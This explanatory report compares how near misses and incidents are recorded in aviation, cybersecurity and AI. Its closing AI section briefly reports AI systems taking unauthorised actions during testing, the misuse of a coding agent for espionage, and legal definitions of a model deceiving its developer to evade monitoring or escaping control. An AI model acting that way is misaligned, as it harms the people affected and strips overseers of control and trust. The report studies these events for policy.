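The worldwide figures come from IATA, the airlines' trade association, as reported in *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* (Transportation Today). The most recent estimate is from *General Aviation Fatal Accident Rate Drops So Far in 2026* (General Aviation News, 2026), which gives a target of 0.91 for the year.

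IATA counts accidents per flight because most of the danger in airline travel is at take-off and landing, and a ten-hour flight has one of each, just like a one-hour flight. If an average airline flight lasts two and a half hours, the world's airlines would have one fatal accident in about 14 million hours, compared with one in about 153,000 hours for American general aviation in 2023. General aviation's fatal accident rate per hour would then be roughly 90 times as high.

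Fatal airline accidents are so rare that a single year's rate is close to useless for detecting a new danger. Including non-fatal accidents helps a little. Airlines averaged 1.27 accidents of all kinds per million flights in 2021–2025, or about seven for each fatal one. But a dangerous airport or faulty procedure could still go decades without an accident. To find such hazards, safety officials need to know about near misses.

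### NASA's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood what a controller's clearance allowed, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

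In 1966 Bobbie Allen, who ran the US government's air safety bureau, called the unused information about incidents a "sleeping giant". He thought people didn't report incidents because they feared lawsuits, new regulation and punishment. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots and doesn't regulate airlines, took over the reports through the new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

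A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member can send NASA a report about anything that seemed unsafe. NASA's staff may phone the reporter for more details. They then remove names and other identifying information, and return the part of the form with the reporter's name. They send alerts about urgent problems to airlines, manufacturers or airports. The reports also go into a public database, where researchers can read what people saw and why they made mistakes.

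The returned strip of paper also protects the reporter. If the FAA later takes action over an accidental violation, the pilot can show the strip to prove they reported it, and the FAA won't impose a penalty, though it may still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, or cases that show a pilot isn't competent to fly. The pilot must have filed the report within ten days. They also can't have committed another violation in the previous five years, so a careless pilot can't keep using the system to escape punishment.

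Railways, hospitals and fire services have copied the arrangement, and some researchers want one for AI. Its success in collecting reports doesn't make it a way of measuring how often things happen, though. The number of reports depends on two unknown quantities:

reports = events × share of events that someone reports

Suppose an airport has 200 dangerous events in one year and people report 10% of them. The next year it has 100 events, but after a safety campaign people report 30%. Reports rise from 20 to 30 while events halve. Dividing the reports by flight hours wouldn't help, because the share reported would still be unknown. Two people may also report the same event, and nobody can report an event they didn't notice.

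The reports do set a minimum for how often a problem occurred. From 1988 to 1994, ASRS received 34,404 reports of aircraft flying past the altitude they were meant to stop at, so NASA could say with confidence that at least that many cases had happened, and probably many more. A minimum may be enough for an official to decide that a problem deserves attention, but it can't show whether the problem is getting better.

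### Data from ordinary flights

Automatic recording does not depend on people choosing what to report. In Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline regularly copies the data from its aircraft's recorders and uses software to search for unusual events, such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. The data also covers uneventful flights, so the airline can calculate a rate. If the software finds 30 fast approaches in 10,000 landings, the rate is 3 per 1,000, and the airline can see whether new training reduces it.

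Patterns are easier to spot when twenty airlines pool their data, because one airline may see an event at a particular airport only twice a year. The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) pools recorder data, pilots' reports and data from other sources. Airlines share data on the understanding that nobody will use it to punish them. AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) quotes Warren Randolph, the acting head of NTSB's aviation office, as saying that such protections were critical to building trust. The protections include Part 193, a federal regulation that limits the FAA's disclosure of information that companies give it voluntarily.

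Randolph traces this cooperation to a series of accidents in the 1990s, when crashes were almost becoming normal. CAST, which dates from those years, studies accidents and shared data, chooses the measures it expects to save the most lives, and asks airlines to adopt them voluntarily. It has claimed that the risk of death in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and it attributes part of the drop to new aircraft and regulations.

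The fall is large, but comparing before and after can't show how much of it came from pooling data. Airlines were replacing old aircraft during the same decade, and more cockpits had equipment that warns of high ground ahead. No group of American airlines went without the programme to serve as a control. Better evidence comes from cases where the data revealed a hazard and someone then removed it. In the Washington case, the FAA had the data but left the hazard in place.

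### Close passes near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, American Airlines Flight 5342 and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided about 278 feet above the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board. The flight, a regional jet carrying 64 people, was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. The Black Hawk, with a crew of three, was flying down the river on a published path called Helicopter Route 4. It was the deadliest American air accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

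Helicopter Route 4 passed beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying over the eastern shoreline at the maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner, and closer if it strayed west. Investigators later found that 49% of the helicopters on the route had exceeded the altitude limits at least once. Separation depended mainly on helicopter pilots seeing and avoiding airliners, day and night.

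Several systems had been recording close passes for years. The figures in the table below come from Homendy and from a presentation by Jana Price (2026), head of the NTSB's data group, in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.

| Source | What it counted near the airport | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by pilots and controllers | Close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters | More than 18 a year |
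| Airliners' collision-avoidance systems | Instructions to a crew to climb or descend | 15 a month |
| Radar data (PDARS) | Aeroplanes and helicopters within 500 feet | 5.6 a month |
| Radar data (PDARS) | Aeroplanes and helicopters within 1,000 feet | 65.6 a month |
| Automated risk detection (ARIA) | Aeroplanes and helicopters within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |

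The last figure is 260 times the first. Part of the gap is due to unreported events, but the systems also use different distances, and many of ARIA's 390 encounters were legal. A helicopter pilot who could see an airliner and was keeping clear of it had no reason to file a report. Only the encounters within 500 feet are unusual enough to resemble what most people call a near miss, and there were about 67 of those a year. That average is uncertain. The radar counts of 348 encounters within 500 feet and 4,067 within 1,000 feet fit 62 months of data, but the stated period, January 2018 to February 2025, is 86 months long, so some months may have been missing.

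Automatic systems also miss some encounters. An airliner's collision-avoidance system doesn't tell a descending crew to climb or dive below 900 feet, because it would give too many false alarms. The average of 15 instructions a month therefore left out encounters at the height where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. Flight 5342's crew heard only "Traffic, traffic", a lower-level warning that they were trained not to manoeuvre in response to.

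Investigators at first had conflicting estimates, and the NTSB formed Price's group to reconcile them. In March 2025, FlightGlobal reported 15,214 close-proximity events between October 2021 and December 2024, and quoted Homendy as saying that the data came from a voluntary reporting system. The total is equivalent to 390 events a month, which matches ARIA's automatic count, so it almost certainly came from ARIA. Many readers would have assumed that pilots had reported all 15,214 events.

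### What each organisation did with the data

The FAA had access to most of these sources, but before the collision it hadn't used the radar data to track close encounters or to check whether helicopters were flying too high. ARIA automatically generated 874 reports of possible risks around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff reviewed each one by hand, mainly to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of them as a near midair collision. Pilots and controllers reported several close calls during the same period. Aircraft can follow every rule and still come dangerously close if the rules are bad, so this kind of review was likely to miss the problem with Route 4.

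The airline, PSA, had a safety programme, took part in ASIAS and reviewed its pilots' reports. But it couldn't see the radar or ARIA data, and it often received details of collision warnings months after the event. The Army had even less information. It didn't take part in ASIAS or have a programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, which could have revealed that they were flying above the limit. Its pilots had filed no reports of near collisions in the area. Frontline pilots said they felt free to raise concerns, so fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain the lack of reports. They may not have noticed many of the encounters, because a helicopter without collision-avoidance equipment can trigger a warning in an airliner while its own crew gets none, and the FAA had no established process for telling the crew afterwards.

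When one helicopter operator learned that its aircraft had been setting off warnings in airliners, it changed its procedures. This is only one case, but it suggests that some of the people who could have reduced the danger were willing to do so but hadn't been told about it.

The FAA had the information it needed to act, because its own controllers had identified the danger. In May 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers in the airport's tower formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the nearby section of Route 4 and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled that senior managers didn't explain why nothing happened. They also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on helicopter charts, including one where the two aircraft later collided. The FAA refused, saying that "hotspots are associated with ground or surface movement".

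The FAA missed other chances. Its rules required annual reviews of helicopter charts, but it couldn't produce a record of any review for Washington. In 2023 the regional control centre asked for fewer arrivals per hour at the airport, and its manager later said the request had gone no higher because it was "too political". Some staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would speak to investigators only after her retirement was final.

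The NTSB's probable cause finding, as quoted in FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, includes the FAA's "failure to act on recommendations to mitigate the risk of a midair collision". The FAA imposed temporary restrictions straight after the crash, which killed 67 people. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urged it to stop helicopters from using that part of Route 4 while airliners were using the runway. Three days later, 44 days after the crash, the FAA removed the section from its charts, a change controllers had been requesting since 2013.

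### Could anyone have predicted it?

A defender of the FAA could argue that the danger is obvious only after a collision, when investigators know which airport and route to examine. The agency oversees hundreds of airports and receives huge numbers of reports, nearly all of them about events that never lead to a crash. Homendy also cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of the conflict alerts controllers receive are nuisance alerts, and controllers at Washington heard them often.

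The working group's proposals are the best answer to this argument, because controllers had identified the right place years before the collision and had suggested a specific remedy. Still, it would help to know how many other places controllers have flagged where no accident followed. If there are thousands, the FAA couldn't have redesigned them all and would have needed a way to rank them.

Near misses are more useful for locating a danger than for predicting how often it will cause an accident. With one collision among roughly 348 encounters within 500 feet, the 95% confidence interval for the chance that an encounter ends in a collision is about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 60. The true chance is probably towards the low end, since investigators studied this airport only because a collision had happened there. An official with these figures before the crash could have justified moving the route,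 because that was fairly easy and a collision would kill dozens of people, but couldn't have predicted whether the collision would happen within a year or within a century.

Major American airlines had no fatal accidents in 2024, so at the start of 2025 the most recent annual national rate of fatal accidents was zero and showed no sign of danger.

*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (NTSB, 2026) makes 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army. Several are about measurement. The FAA had never had an objective definition of a close encounter, and NTSB wants it to adopt one, publish a database of where these encounters happen, and tell the operators involved while the data still exist. NTSB also wants the Army to start monitoring its helicopters' flights.

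Better data would have helped PSA and the Army, which didn't know how often close passes happened. It would probably have helped the FAA less, because the agency already had the controllers' warnings and had turned down their proposals. To address this, the NTSB recommended an independent review of the safety culture in the FAA's air traffic organisation and an audit of how it manages risk and shares data, with the results made public.

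## What data exist on cyber incidents

Cybersecurity has records of software flaws and records of attacks. The flaw records are public and use the same identifiers worldwide, so researchers can use them to make and check predictions. Records of attacks are scattered among insurers, police forces, regulators and security companies. Nobody knows what share of all attacks they contain, so nobody can calculate an attack rate comparable to the accident rates that aviation authorities publish every year.

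### Lists of flaws

Most publicly reported flaws get an identifier on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), which the non-profit MITRE runs with US government money. CVE-2025-53770, for example, is a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that Chinese groups exploited in July 2025. Because everyone uses the same identifiers, a researcher can match one company's scans of office networks with another's records of attacks. The list had more than 318,000 entries by June 2026, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*.

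A growing CVE list doesn't mean that software is becoming more dangerous, because finding and fixing a flaw adds an entry while making the software safer. In the first quarter of 2026, CVE disclosures by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rose by 164%. SecurityBrief (2026) reports that FIRST, an international association of security teams, attributes the rise to AI tools that searched for flaws in Firefox.

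NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds details to the entries, such as which products have the flaw and how severe it is. Severity is scored from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage that would do. *Ties at the Top* (2026) notes that the basic CVSS score isn't a probability of exploitation, and cites research in which different people scored flaws inconsistently. The score is also a poor way to choose what to fix first. A company that fixed everything scoring 7.0 or higher would have to fix more than half of all published flaws, and attackers will use only a small fraction of them.

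Since November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a list called Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). It had 1,526 entries in February 2026, about half a percent of the CVE list. KEV gives the date CISA added each flaw, not the date attackers began to use it, so it can't show how quickly exploitation started.

Attackers may be exploiting a flaw even if it isn't on CISA's KEV list. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* refers to evidence that attackers exploit around 12,000 flaws every month, about eight times the number on the list. Much of the gap comes from what each organization counts. Empirical Security includes attempts that sensors detect, whether or not they succeed, while CISA lists a flaw only if it has reliable evidence of real attacks and can recommend a remedy.

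### A forecast that researchers can check

FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists among the model's inputs the flaw's age, the product's vendor, words in the description, mentions online and any published exploit code. The model recalculates every score daily. GitHub (2024) gives the example of a flaw with an estimated 90.534% chance of exploitation in that 30-day period, a higher score than 95% of other flaws have.

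To test version 3, *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) took the model's predictions for 1 December 2022 and compared them with evidence of exploitation over the following 30 days. Suppose a security team fixes every flaw that scores above some cut-off. Two numbers then describe how good its choices were:

efficiency = exploited flaws that the team fixed / all flaws that the team fixed

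coverage = exploited flaws that the team fixed / all exploited flaws

Lowering the cut-off raises coverage, because the team fixes more flaws, but usually lowers efficiency. With version 2 and a cut-off of 16%, efficiency was 45.5% and coverage 44.8%. For every 100 flaws that attackers exploited, the team would have fixed about 98 flaws, of which 45 were among the exploited 100. The F1 score combines the two measures:

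F1 = 2 × efficiency × coverage / (efficiency + coverage)

The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the trade-off between efficiency and coverage over all cut-offs. A perfect model would score 1 on either measure.

| EPSS version | AUC | Best-known cut-off's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.361 |
| 2 | 0.429 | 0.451 |
| 3 | 0.780 | 0.728 |

Empirical Security, which trains EPSS, released version 5 in June 2026. On data for 4 May 2026, version 5 scored 0.633 on the company's ranking measure, compared with 0.514 for version 4 and about 0.025 for random guessing. These scores come from different data than those in the table, so they don't show that EPSS got worse after version 3. Empirical Security found that version 3 had become slightly less accurate over two years, which is a reason to keep testing a model after its release.

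Predicted probabilities should also be right on average. If the model gives 1,000 flaws a 20% chance each, attackers should exploit about 200 of them. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) checked the original model in this way and found it fairly well calibrated. But half of the flaws that attackers went on to exploit had scored 5.7% or less, so a company that ignored everything below 10% would have missed most of them.

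EPSS scores can be checked only against exploitation that sensors detect. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) argues that EPSS is biased towards flaws whose exploitation is commonly detected. If a spy agency uses a flaw against three carefully chosen targets, the attacks may never appear in the data, and a low score that was wrong could be counted as correct. EPSS also can't score a flaw that has no CVE entry yet, and according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), one analysis found that attackers had used 29% of KEV flaws before their public disclosure. Outsiders can't fully repeat the tests because FIRST doesn't share the underlying data or the model.

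### Why nobody has checked an AI capability test this way

No developer or government institute has published a comparable check of a dangerous capability evaluation. An EPSS score is a forecast of a defined event by a fixed date. When AISI reports that a model completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 runs, it isn't forecasting anything outside the simulation, so no later event could prove the result wrong.

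Even if testers turned their scores into forecasts, they would have few cases to check them against. EPSS covers hundreds of thousands of flaws, and attackers exploit thousands of them a month. Companies release perhaps a few dozen leading AI models a year. If testers gave each of 20 models a 10% chance of causing a certain kind of attack, they would expect two attacks, and they could learn little about the forecasts' accuracy from seeing none or four.

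The outcomes are also harder to record. A sensor can often recognise an attempt to exploit a particular flaw from the data sent to the machine, but that data rarely shows whether an AI model wrote the attack, or which one. A high score on a capability test may also prevent the outcome it predicts, because the developer responds by restricting the model. This problem is milder for EPSS, because attackers often keep trying to exploit high-scoring flaws even though companies hurry to fix them.

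A narrower, more practical check would be to record which real flaws an AI model can exploit in tests, then see whether attackers use those flaws sooner or more often than others. This would test one link between a capability score and real attacks, though a flaw that is easy for an AI model to exploit may be easy for people too. *FORGE* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that attempt exploits, notes that no automated system feeds such test results back at scale to calibrate EPSS or CVSS.

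### Verizon's collection of breaches

The best-known collection of actual attacks is the annual report by Verizon, an American telecoms company. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches. Verizon defines an incident as an event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or the equipment that holds it. A breach is an incident in which someone unauthorised definitely obtained data. An attack that floods a website with traffic is therefore usually an incident but not a breach.

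Almost a hundred organisations supply cases, including police forces, insurers, law firms and companies that investigate attacks. Verizon converts the cases into a shared vocabulary called VERIS, which records four things about each one:

- the actor, such as a criminal gang or a careless employee
- the action, in seven categories: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental
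- the asset affected, such as a server
- the attribute that the attack compromised, for example the confidentiality of customer files

One breach can involve several actions. If a criminal tricks an employee into giving up a password and then installs malware, the breach counts under social, hacking and malware, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.

SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that Verizon counted 12,195 breaches in the previous edition. The count has since nearly doubled, but this doesn't show that breaches themselves did, because Verizon also added contributors and expanded its bulk collection of data on large extortion and espionage campaigns and on ransomware gangs. Verizon's categories change too. The share of breaches that began with stolen or guessed passwords fell from 22% to 13%, but Verizon had started to count pretexting, in which an attacker invents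 a story to win someone's trust, as a separate way in. Without that change the share would have been 16%, so the reclassification accounts for about a third of the fall.

Ransomware was involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's report. In an appendix, the risk consultant Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to take this as a company's chance of being hit. If 2% of similar companies have a breach each year that would reach Verizon's files, a company's annual chance of such a breach involving ransomware is about 1%. If 10% do, the chance is nearly 5%. Verizon can't say which is closer, because it has no count of the companies that could have had a breach.

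Verizon gives a margin of error of at most 0.9 percentage points for breaches, but this covers only random sampling error. Verizon calls its data a "sample of convenience", meaning the cases that contributors happened to have. Ransomware gangs publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, so those cases are easy to collect, while governments keep quiet about breaches of secret systems. Collecting twice as many cases in the same way would shrink the margin of error without removing this bias.

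Verizon's figures on repairs are much closer to a rate, because security companies scan the same kinds of networks whether or not anyone attacks them. In data from more than 13,000 organisations, the share of KEV flaws that organisations had fixed completely fell from 38% to 26% in a year, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. The typical organisation also had 16 of these flaws to fix, up from 11, which may explain much of the decline. These organisations all pay for scanning, so others may well be slower to fix flaws.

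### Complaints and insurance claims

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded 859,532 complaints from the public and $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, mostly from fraud such as fake investments. Only some of these cases involved breaking into a computer. Victims decide whether to complain, and the FBI's figure for ransomware losses leaves out lost business and the cost of repairs. The totals help show which frauds cost people the most, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of cyberattacks.

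Unlike Verizon and the FBI, insurers can calculate a rate, because they know how many policies they have sold and can divide claims by that number. But companies with weak security may fail to get insurance, small losses fall below the deductible, and changes to policy wording can change the number of claims even when the number of attacks stays the same. Insurers also have commercial reasons not to publish their data.

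Some data on cyber incidents are public. Verizon has published a companion study of costs that uses insurance claims. IBM's 2026 cost study, by contrast, covers 602 chosen breaches, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). An average from those breaches can help a company imagine what a breach might cost, but not how likely it is to have one.

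### Laws that require reports

Governments are trying to fill the gaps by making companies report attacks. The main American and European rules differ in who must report and who gets to see the result:

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule (US) | Companies with publicly traded shares | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | The public |
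| NIS2 (EU) | Mostly medium and large organisations in important sectors | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | National authorities |
| CIRCIA (US, pending) | About 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, under the proposed rule | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA |

An incident is material under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A large bank may therefore not disclose an attack that would have ruined a small bank. The rule suits investors, but researchers who counted attacks from these disclosures would be applying a different threshold to each company.

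CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, would produce the most complete American record of cyber incidents. Congress passed it in 2022, but CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule and then its own target of September 2026. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). It is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Until then, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

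Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes companies' objections to the number of organisations covered and to a definition of an incident that they say would flood CISA with minor cases. Their concern about minor cases is reasonable, since FAA staff reviewed hundreds of automatic reports near Washington without spotting the danger. But a narrower definition would make the data less complete. The proposed definition already excludes near misses, because an event must "actually" jeopardise a system to count. NIS2 defines near misses and lets organisations report them voluntarily.

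### Missing attacks and missing denominators

An air crash leaves wreckage, but a company may never learn that someone copied its files. Other companies know about a breach and don't disclose it. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021), a workshop report published by Harvard's Belfer Center, describes a widespread belief among security professionals that companies avoid reporting incidents even when the law requires it. This belief isn't based on a count, since hidden incidents are hard to measure, but Verizon also accepts that many breaches go unreported.

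Even if every victim reported, researchers would still have to agree on what to divide the number of attacks by to calculate a rate. They could use the number of companies, computers, employees or hours online, and the choice matters as much as the choice between flights and flight hours in aviation. If they use companies, a hospital group with 50,000 computers counts the same as a hairdresser with one laptop.

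It is unclear how to count attacks. In November 2025 a criminal group broke into Gainsight, a software supplier, and used it to reach 285 of its customers' accounts at Salesforce, a company that stores sales records. This counts as one break-in or 286, depending on the definition. About 48% of the breaches in Verizon's latest report involved a third party in some way, so the choice of definition affects a large part of the data.

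Without a denominator, it is also hard to tell which products are safe. The Belfer Center report lists statistical questions for researchers to answer, including which products attackers hit most often and whether this merely reflects how many people use them. An aviation authority can compare two types of airliner by dividing accidents by flights, but a buyer choosing between two brands of office firewall has no comparable official figure.

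Records of security flaws are better than records of incidents, but they depend on a few underfunded institutions. In February 2024 NIST began adding details to new entries in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) much more slowly. In March 2025 it said that submissions had risen by 32% in 2024 and that the backlog of entries awaiting details was still growing. A flaw in the backlog already has a CVE identifier, but automated tools may be unable to identify which products it affects.

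The CVE list itself nearly lost its funding a month later. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract would run out the next day, and CISA extended it for 11 months at the last moment. Security companies worldwide rely on the list, so a lapse could have led them to give the same flaw different names. The scare led some CVE board members to announce a foundation to make the list less dependent on one government.

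### A safety board for cyberattacks

A committee of the US National Research Council suggested a national repository of cyber incidents in 1991 and cited aviation's investigators as one model. Many people have since called for a "cyber NTSB", but few worked out the details. At an online Belfer Center workshop in spring 2021, more than 70 experts discussed how such a body might work. Knake and colleagues take responsibility for the conclusions of the resulting report, which isn't a consensus statement.

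Their main finding was that nobody conducted authoritative, independent investigations to learn from attacks and publish the lessons. Companies that respond to attacks concentrate on removing the intruder and getting the business running again. Working out why the attack succeeded costs more and may embarrass the client. Police investigate to convict criminals, and insurers mostly need to know whether to pay. Investigators rarely say in public which security products failed, so other customers keep buying them.

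Some senior people at the workshop disagreed, arguing that the causes of major incidents are already well known and that most companies fail to follow basic advice such as installing updates. One participant asked why, in that case, there were so many different security standards. Another had been an expert witness in a lawsuit over an attack analysed in a peer-reviewed paper, and said that the paper got the causes wrong and that the true facts weren't public. This single anecdote shows how a mistake can survive in the published record when only lawyers see the evidence, though not how often this happens.

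A harder objection is that attackers would read the board's reports too, and might learn which defences to avoid. Aviation investigators seldom face this problem, since most crashes are accidents, and the NTSB hands the lead to the FBI when a crash looks deliberate. Knake and colleagues suggest restricting the most sensitive findings to classified channels. They also argue that silence helps attackers, who can use one method against many victims. This seems right for common methods that criminals already know, such as stolen passwords, but it is less convincing for a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

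Companies also fear lawsuits. Many hire investigators through a law firm to keep the findings confidential, but a court may still order the company to hand over the underlying facts, so companies have a reason not to ask too many questions. The workshop report recommends separating fact-finding from fault-finding and protecting companies that share information. But customers whose medical records have leaked may need those facts to win compensation, and the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to protect the records. Knake and colleagues accept that the right balance will be difficult to find. They expect that the board would need the power to compel evidence, because companies are unlikely to cooperate fully by choice.

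The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board while the workshop was still running. The board had members from government and industry but no power to compel evidence. President Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies had reached government agencies through a software update, but the board never published a review of that attack. Its first report, in 2022, was about a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software.

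The US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service is the best evidence that a board for investigating cyber incidents can work. Microsoft cooperated, and the board still concluded publicly that the company could have prevented the attack. It published its findings even though a hostile state was responsible and might learn from them. But the board couldn't establish how the intruders had obtained the digital key they used, because Microsoft didn't know. Computer logs are often incomplete or deleted after a few months, and no law requires companies to install an equivalent of an aircraft's crash-proof recorder.

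In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies, and never published its findings. A new administration could stop the board's work with a memo because it was created by executive order and its members had other jobs. The National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, is established by law and has its own staff.

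Knake and colleagues also recommended collecting near misses, such as an attack that got past two defences before a third stopped it. Companies have less to fear from reporting a near miss, because no customer records have leaked and a lawsuit is unlikely. According to the Belfer Center's description of the project, people had proposed a system like aviation's for reporting cyber near misses, but nobody had run even a trial.

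## What is recorded when AI systems cause or nearly cause harm

No authority counts AI incidents the way aviation authorities count accidents. Volunteers and an international organisation collect news reports, AI companies publish selected cases of misuse, and a few governments require developers to report the worst events. Since July 2026, companies have also disclosed dozens of cases in which their own systems took unauthorised actions during training or testing. Each record has its own definition of an incident, so an event may appear in several records or in none.

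### Databases built from news reports

The best-known public list is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which volunteers started in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. An incident is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Editors don't investigate the allegations, so an entry shows only that someone made a claim and the editors thought it worth listing. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

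The increase could mean that AI did more harm, but people also used AI more and journalists wrote about it more. As with pilots' reports to NASA, nobody knows what share of events gets reported.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incidents monitor that relies on software instead of volunteers. The software scans news from around the world and groups articles that seem to describe the same event, so the monitor lists thousands of events. The OECD defines an incident as an event that led to actual harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. A near miss can therefore count as an incident in the AIID and a hazard in the OECD's monitor, which is one reason not to compare their totals.

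Both lists depend on publicity. If the dental agent in the invented example had knocked a billing company's server offline, a local newspaper might have covered it, but nobody outside the company would have heard about the login that a filter blocked.

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe two similar lists, AIAAIC and the AI Vulnerability Database. They call such databases a good first step, but find that they lack support from industry and government and often lack the information needed to prevent a repeat. A news article may report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice without giving the model's version, its settings or the number of similar conversations that went well. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) come from civil society, whereas an American database of dam failures draws on federal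 programmes and the engineers who look after the dams.

### Developers' reports of misuse

Developers can see how people use their models, but journalists usually can't. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days investigating it, closing accounts and warning victims. A small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

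The case is good evidence that this kind of misuse has happened at least once. The 80% to 90% figure is harder to assess because Anthropic didn't name the victims or publish the technical traces that other security teams would need to check its account. It also sells the model, so it has an interest in appearing vigilant and in the model appearing capable.

Reports like this one can't show how common misuse is. A developer can see misuse only of its own models, catches only some of it, and chooses which cases to publish. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no record with its developer. For this reason, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should extend beyond developers to the other companies that supply and run AI systems.

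Developers also exchange information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum described this channel in slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Members share information about weaknesses in models, threats to models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting to governments.

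### What the law requires

As of November 2025, only China, South Korea, California and the European Union had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. China's rules require companies to report illegal content, which is different from hacking or loss of control. New York and Illinois have since passed laws modelled on California's (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

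| Law | Enforceable from | Deadline for a report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A new state office called DIGIT |
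| EU, AI Act | August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | The European Commission's AI Office |

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are large developers. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

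The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a report of a "critical safety incident", which can be any of these events:

- Someone gets at a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the deception.

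A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control. This threshold is far higher than any in aviation, where a broken ankle can make an event reportable.

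Lawmakers set some of these limits late in the process. San Francisco Public Press reported in September 2025 that California had narrowed its requirement so that hacking had to be reported only in cases of physical harm, while New York's bill at that stage also covered potential harm. New York's governor later negotiated changes that brought the state's law closer to California's.

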